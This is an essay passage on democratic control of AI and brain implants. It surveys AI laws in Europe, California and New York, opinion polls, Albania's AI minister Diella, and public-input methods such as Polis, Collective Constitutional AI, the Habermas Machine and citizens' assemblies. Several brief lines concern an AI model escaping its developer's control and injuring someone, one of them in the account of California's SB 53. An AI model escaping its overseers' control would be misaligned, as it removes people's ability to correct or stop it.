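Europe has been slower to regulate ordinary uses of AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants, have been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028. The delay had more to do with unfinished technical standards and lobbying about compliance costs than with attention to superintelligence, although Gebru and Torres might see it as proof that superintelligence distracts people from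 present harms.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and let employees warn officials about dangers. Reportable incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. SB 53 lets the public learn more about what companies are doing, but it gives no official the power to block a release.

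New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature's original bill would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version without that ban, then signed it.

In both states, fear of powerful AI gave the public more control than it had before, though less than many legislators wanted. California passed another law, SB 243, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, after parents blamed companion chatbots for their children's suicides. It regulates these chatbots and lets people harmed by a violation sue the company themselves.

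The federal government has tried to block state laws like these. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the final decision still belongs to Congress or the courts.

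Supporters of the ban argued that differing state rules would slow American companies down in a race with China. Here talk of powerful AI has worked against public control, much as Khlaaf says. But the companies are divided. Investors and executives, including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million behind a political group that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Because AI companies are paying for both campaigns, this division may not reassure voters who worry about corporate power.

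On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, but NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

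In the accord, a president who had rejected guardrails for AI earlier that month promised outside audits, probably in part because of alarm about superintelligence. But Congress didn't vote on the accord, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The government can still pressure companies that want its contracts, though a president can use that power for any purpose, and citizens would find it hard to check.

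### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans want superhuman AI delayed or never built, and an earlier poll had a similar result. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for regulation, had YouGov ask about 1,100 Americans whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. It reported that 63% said yes and 16% said no.

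In the spring of 2025, Gallup, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty per cent said it should. The question didn't mention superintelligence, so the result shows support for regulation and not for a ban.

Public support for brain implants depends on their purpose. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought their widespread use would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. But 77% favoured using such implants to help paralysed people move. Respondents distinguished between treatment and enhancement, which Kompridis says regulators can't do clearly.

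People were more open to AI in government than these results suggest. In January 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving the seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, but in Britain 69% were against. The question combined two proposals, so people who dislike politicians might have said yes mainly because they wanted fewer of them. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had never talked to the kind of system they were asked about.

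No federal or state rule described here lets officials stop a company from building superintelligence, so American law is far from what these majorities say they want. That gap is some evidence that the public has little control, but weaker evidence of a special problem with AI, because Congress also fails to pass popular measures on many other subjects.

### Albania's machine minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. Corruption in public contracts is a serious problem in Albania, and Rama said Diella would make tenders completely free of it. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and its members protested noisily when the government played a video speech by Diella in parliament.

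Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website, where it helps people find services and obtain official documents. The government said Diella had helped issue more than 36,000 documents by the time of the announcement. Awarding contracts is a very different job, and Rama said Diella would take it over step by step. In the months after the appointment, the government published little about how the system would evaluate bids or how a losing company could appeal.

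Diella doesn't hold power in law either. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so a human politician is still accountable for what it does. That is better than having nobody accountable, but it also means that Diella is not independent of the government whose contracts it is supposed to keep free of corruption. Rama could blame the software for an unpopular contract award while keeping control of the people who run it.

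The people behind Diella matter more than the avatar. A state agency developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. Neither had been convicted, but the case shows why a machine that can't be bribed is not enough to prevent corruption, because people still write its instructions, choose its data and decide which contracts it processes. Wiener's warning about people who use machines to increase their control fits Diella better than stories about a computer taking over.

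### Did the idea of the singularity cause this?

Private companies have gained power over AI. Stanford's AI Index found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies, and that hopes of newcomers disrupting the market have faded. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large companies themselves, but their growth changed who holds power more than it spread power, especially as both rely on larger companies for computing.

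Much of this would probably have happened without Good or Kurzweil. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations, and no universities, can afford it. Technology companies also became very powerful through businesses unrelated to superintelligence. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. Google paid more than $26 billion for such deals in 2021.

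The idea influenced what some of these companies tried to build, as the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI shows. It may also help them raise money and fend off regulators. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute complains that companies present general AI as the next big step with little proof of how big it will be. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes that complaint less convincing than it was in 2025, but investors and politicians still have to trust much of the companies' account.

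*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* adds a reason to think the idea is bad for democracy in particular. It describes an "up wing" tradition of treating technology as a way to escape political disputes altogether, which is now influential in both Big Tech and the US government. Someone who expects greater intelligence to solve every other problem has little reason to wait for a parliament to decide. Yet the executives said to hold this view spend heavily on lobbying and elections, so they evidently think politics can still stop them.

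Fear of superintelligence has also helped legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany pass rules that the companies would not have written. The record therefore supports Davis's claim that companies make most of the important decisions about AI, but not his view that the singularity drives them. Competition law, public computing and stronger regulators would reduce the companies' power even if people still believed in the singularity.

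## What democratic alternatives have been proposed and tried?

Weakening the companies would not by itself give the public a say in what AI developers build or what people may do to their own brains. Some transhumanists and their critics have proposed ways to give the public that say, and researchers and governments have tested a few methods on a small scale.

### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

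James Hughes outlined his programme in the essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) and gave his fullest account of it in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In the essay, he argued that left-wing critics of biotechnology confuse technologies with the power relations around them. He wanted regulators to require proof that an enhancement is safe, and national health insurance to pay for it so that not only the rich would benefit. He also proposed a guaranteed income, because he expected automation to leave many people without work. He thought libertarian transhumanists should support all this because frightened voters might otherwise ban the technologies, and because enhanced people would be a minority who needed a strong state to protect them.

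No insurance scheme can pay for everything. According to The New Atlantis, Hughes suggested using quality-adjusted life years to ration both treatments and enhancements. These are years of life multiplied by a health score, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. An operation that gives someone ten more years at 0.8 is worth 8 units, and a device that raises someone from 0.9 to 1 for 40 years is worth 4. If the operation costs $80,000 and the device $20,000, the device is the better buy, at $5,000 a unit instead of $10,000. But a healthy person already scores 1, so the scale can't measure the benefit of a memory better than any healthy person's. Somebody would have to extend the scale and decide how much such a memory is worth.

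Fair access to an enhancement doesn't settle whether people should use it. The New Atlantis objects that transhumanists reduce the problem to safety and distribution, and never ask whether satisfying some desires would make people worse or whether a wise society would leave some powers undeveloped. The philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar complaint about genetic enhancement in *The Case against Perfection*, which concludes that the pursuit of perfection is flawed for reasons beyond safety and fairness. If the state gave every child a safe pill that made them more competitive, access would be equal, but many parents might still wish that no child took it.

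Hughes could answer that a democracy has to debate what is worth having when it decides what its insurance covers. That is true, but a government can still allow an enhancement that it refuses to pay for. His essay also assumes that the technologies "will most likely not be stopped", so the public can choose only the terms on which they are introduced.

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thinks Hughes gives the public too much power. According to IEET, he charges that democratic transhumanists have "fetishized" democratic decisions over the protection of minority rights. For example, a majority vote to ban brain implants would override the rights of the minority who want them.

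Hughes's promise of access for all also has a practical problem. *Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts* argues that people will never all get an enhancement at the same time, because time and resources are finite. Public funding would shorten the delay but not remove it, so if the enhancement makes people better at earning and persuading, those who get it early could be far ahead by the time everyone else has it.

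### A singularity without nation states

Hughes's politics are not unusual among transhumanists. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) cites his own survey, in which progressives outnumbered libertarians by two to one. Hughes wants to strengthen the state, but other writers would do without it.

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine "distributed social governance", in which people, enhanced people and machines would form temporary groups around shared outlooks, and nation states would disappear. Anyone who wanted a mission to Mars would put their own money or skills into it. They take open-source software as their model. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 about half the world's web servers ran it.

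Veitas and Weinbaum admit that such groups would lack the formal legitimacy of representative institutions. The groups would also give people little protection from one another. A programmer who dislikes Apache can copy the code and change it, but she can't escape the effects of a superintelligence that another group has built. If people fund whatever they like with their own money, the rich will decide most of what happens, unless technology has already brought the abundance that Veitas and Weinbaum hope for.

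Morem argues in *Accelerating Politics* that technology is already spreading power. In Morem's account, factories and room-sized computers favoured central control, and small, cheap computers undermined it. This argument applies poorly to AI because so few organisations can afford to train a leading model, though it was a reasonable lesson to draw from the personal computer.

### Feenberg on changing the design

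The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks the public can influence a technology by contesting its design. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argues that engineers usually have several designs that would work, and that their choice reflects whose interests they took into account. Once one design becomes standard, people forget there was a choice and treat the design as technically necessary.

His example is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers killed thousands of Americans. Safer boilers were possible, but they cost more, and boat owners resisted regulation until Congress passed an effective law in 1852. After that, engineers treated safety as part of what made a boiler good. Users can also change a technology without a law. In the 1980s the French telephone company gave households a terminal called Minitel for looking up information, and they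 used it to send each other messages.

Feenberg's approach suits brain implants well. Patients could demand implants that more than one company can repair, or the right to refuse a software update. These design choices would have helped the people whom Second Sight left without support. His approach is less useful against superintelligence. Minitel's users could change what the machine was for because it was in their homes, and Congress had decades of steamboat boiler explosions to learn from. If superintelligence is as dangerous as some of its developers say, people may not survive the first accident to learn from it.

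### Many tools instead of one intelligence

*How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Glen Weyl and colleagues, argues that AI companies treat intelligence as something a machine has on its own, when much of human intelligence comes from people working together. It concludes that trying to build machines that match and replace people wastes effort and concentrates power among engineers. The paper calls on funders to support many different tools that help people cooperate, and gives Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as examples.

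Weyl, an economist, developed this idea with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, in their book *Plurality* (2024). Taiwan's best-known experiment used Polis, a website where people write short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They can't reply to one another, which removes much of the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. In 2015 taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers used it to discuss how the government should regulate Uber, and the rules that followed drew on what they agreed about licences and insurance.

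In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held a consultation that dealt with AI directly. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. They favoured making platforms verify their advertisers and share liability for the losses. Parliament passed a law along these lines in July. The participants could only advise, and the government already had good reasons to act against fraud, but few public consultations lead to a law within four months.

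These successes don't show that cooperative tools can replace general AI. A company can sell one general system for all the purposes the separate tools serve, and those tools increasingly run on general systems. Even if governments funded every project in *Plurality*, they would still have to decide whether to let anyone build a superintelligence.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that deciding what general AI should aim for isn't purely technical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and judges it worth having. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition while being bad at comforting a child, which parents do unpaid. Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an average American home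 and make coffee, while some researchers exclude physical tasks. Each definition gives engineers a different target, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that large companies exercise power without legitimacy when they alone choose it.

This is a good argument for letting the public help choose what AI developers aim for. It is less relevant to risk, because Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence.

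### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that Siddarth co-founded, let members of the public write the principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic already used Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a model learns by comparing possible answers against them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of using a list from 1,002 American adults instead.

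Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group likely to agree with it by the share of the other, and kept those that scored above about 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.38, so it fails even if the first group is much larger.

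*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds this promising but calls it a kind of majority rule. That label is partly unfair, since the scoring lets either group block a statement. But it does little to protect a minority spread across both groups. If a statement offends 5% of each group and everyone else supports it, it scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

Roughly half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well in mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to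 answer.

The experiment did not establish that the public's model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how well such models follow a particular principle. Participants also never decided what the model should do when two principles conflict, although much of the disagreement about values concerns such conflicts.

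The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race, and the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They also removed proposals that a constitution could not implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They would presumably have removed a proposal not to build the system for the same reason.

The participants changed one research model, and Anthropic decided what to do with the results. In 2024 it added a principle about disability rights from the experiment to the constitution of its commercial models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer one, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts and without a public vote. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and had changed some of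 its rules as a result, but like Anthropic, it chose which suggestions to accept. This method could give the public a say in how a superintelligence should behave, if training could make it obey, but not in whether to build one, because the method starts with a company that is already building.

### The Habermas Machine

Participants in Polis vote on each other's statements but don't work out a position together. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system intended to help people work out a shared position, and published their results in *Science* in October 2024. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, who was not involved.

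Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning draft in writing, and the system produces a revised version.

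More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's clearer and less biased. Their opinions also moved closer together, by about as much as if four people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly divided question. A further trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population had similar results.

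These effects are modest, and agreement is an incomplete measure of success, since a group can agree on something false and the machine didn't check facts. Habermas wanted citizens to give reasons and answer objections, but the participants never spoke to each other. Each person wrote to a machine that combined their responses. Nothing depended on the result, so the experiments can't show whether people would accept the machine's wording when they might lose money or a right.

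The system could draft a statement about superintelligence or implants as easily as one about the voting age. But if people were asked whether Google should build a superintelligence, Google's own model would be summarising the public's view of Google, so an independent body would have to run the system and each participant would need to be able to reject its summary.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

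In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people partly at random, as courts choose juries, and give them time to question experts and argue before making recommendations. In November 2025 one met in Lausanne to discuss AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to give up four days. The organisers used a weighted lottery to choose 40 of them, matching the population as closely as possible by age, sex, education and politics.

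The 40 participants produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent audit body and a label for work made by humans. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master", and asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. None of the proposals would limit how powerful an AI system may be, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable.

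The choice of organiser may have influenced the results. EPFL is a technical university that does AI research, the head speaker came from its AI Center, and one of the proposals names EPFL as a possible recipient of long-term public funding. The participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, and they left with a more favourable view of AI. That may have been because they had learned more about it, but an assembly on superintelligence would need organisers with nothing to gain from its conclusions.

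In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County in the US state of Washington asked an assembly how its administration should use AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that 29 residents spent three weekends, about 40 hours, on their recommendations. Their question was narrower than the Swiss one, but the county can act on the recommendations itself.

Neither assembly could decide anything, but advice can still have a large effect if somebody has promised to act on it. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed the following year. By contrast, President Macron's government weakened or dropped many of the proposals of a French climate assembly, although he had promised to pass them on "without filter".

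Xiyue (2026) recognises in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies don't suit every question about AI. Forty citizens can't work out how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but they can say how much risk is worth taking for a faster cure for cancer. Brain implants are a good subject because a national government can license them and they are developing slowly enough for people to discuss them first. In 2022 a British jury of 21 people discussed editing embryos' genes, and most wanted the government to consider allowing it for serious genetic conditions. All 21 had personal experience of such conditions. An assembly on implants would likewise have to decide how many seats to give to paralysed people, who have the most to gain, and how many to people who fear that employers will one day expect them to have one.

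Superintelligence is harder for an assembly to govern because a Swiss assembly can't bind a company in California. A proposal in Fortune (2023) called for a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and draft a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out policies for their own countries. The global assembly might show governments where people in rival countries agree, but those governments would still have to make and enforce a treaty.

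### Is deliberation too slow?

The Swiss participants worried that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Three months passed between their last meeting and the final report. One estimate in early 2026 was that the length of task AI systems can complete grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it would increase by more than three-quarters in three months. Even if an assembly studies the latest models, they may be outdated by the time it publishes its advice.

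Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would vote on every bill according to her views, though she could step in whenever she liked. Lavi acknowledges that the people powerful enough to set this up would then have to give up their power. The delegates could vote quickly, but only by applying opinions people already held, and most people have no settled opinion on a new question such as whether an uploaded mind may vote. Lavi also suggests that people might no longer need a secret ballot, but whoever ran the delegates would know how every citizen voted.

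Much of the delay comes from setting up an assembly rather than from the discussion, for which the Swiss citizens needed only four days together. A University of Edinburgh report in 2026 called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, which would already have staff and could rotate its members. DDI's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* says the report came from a one-day meeting of 99 participants. The organisers describe that meeting as a stakeholder assembly, so it was not itself a citizens' assembly.

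The public can also set rules in advance, so that it doesn't have to make decisions as fast as the technology changes. Citizens could agree, for instance, that no company may start a training run above a certain size without a regulator's permission, and that the regulator must refuse unless independent evaluators can show that people would keep control. Officials would then apply the rule to each new model, and an assembly could review the rule every year. Similarly, central banks can change interest rates overnight, but they pursue goals that legislatures set years earlier.

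This would fail if the rule came too late, or if better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with training runs too small to need permission. But people can also change the speed of development. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 lasted more than three times as long as the Swiss assembly was in session.
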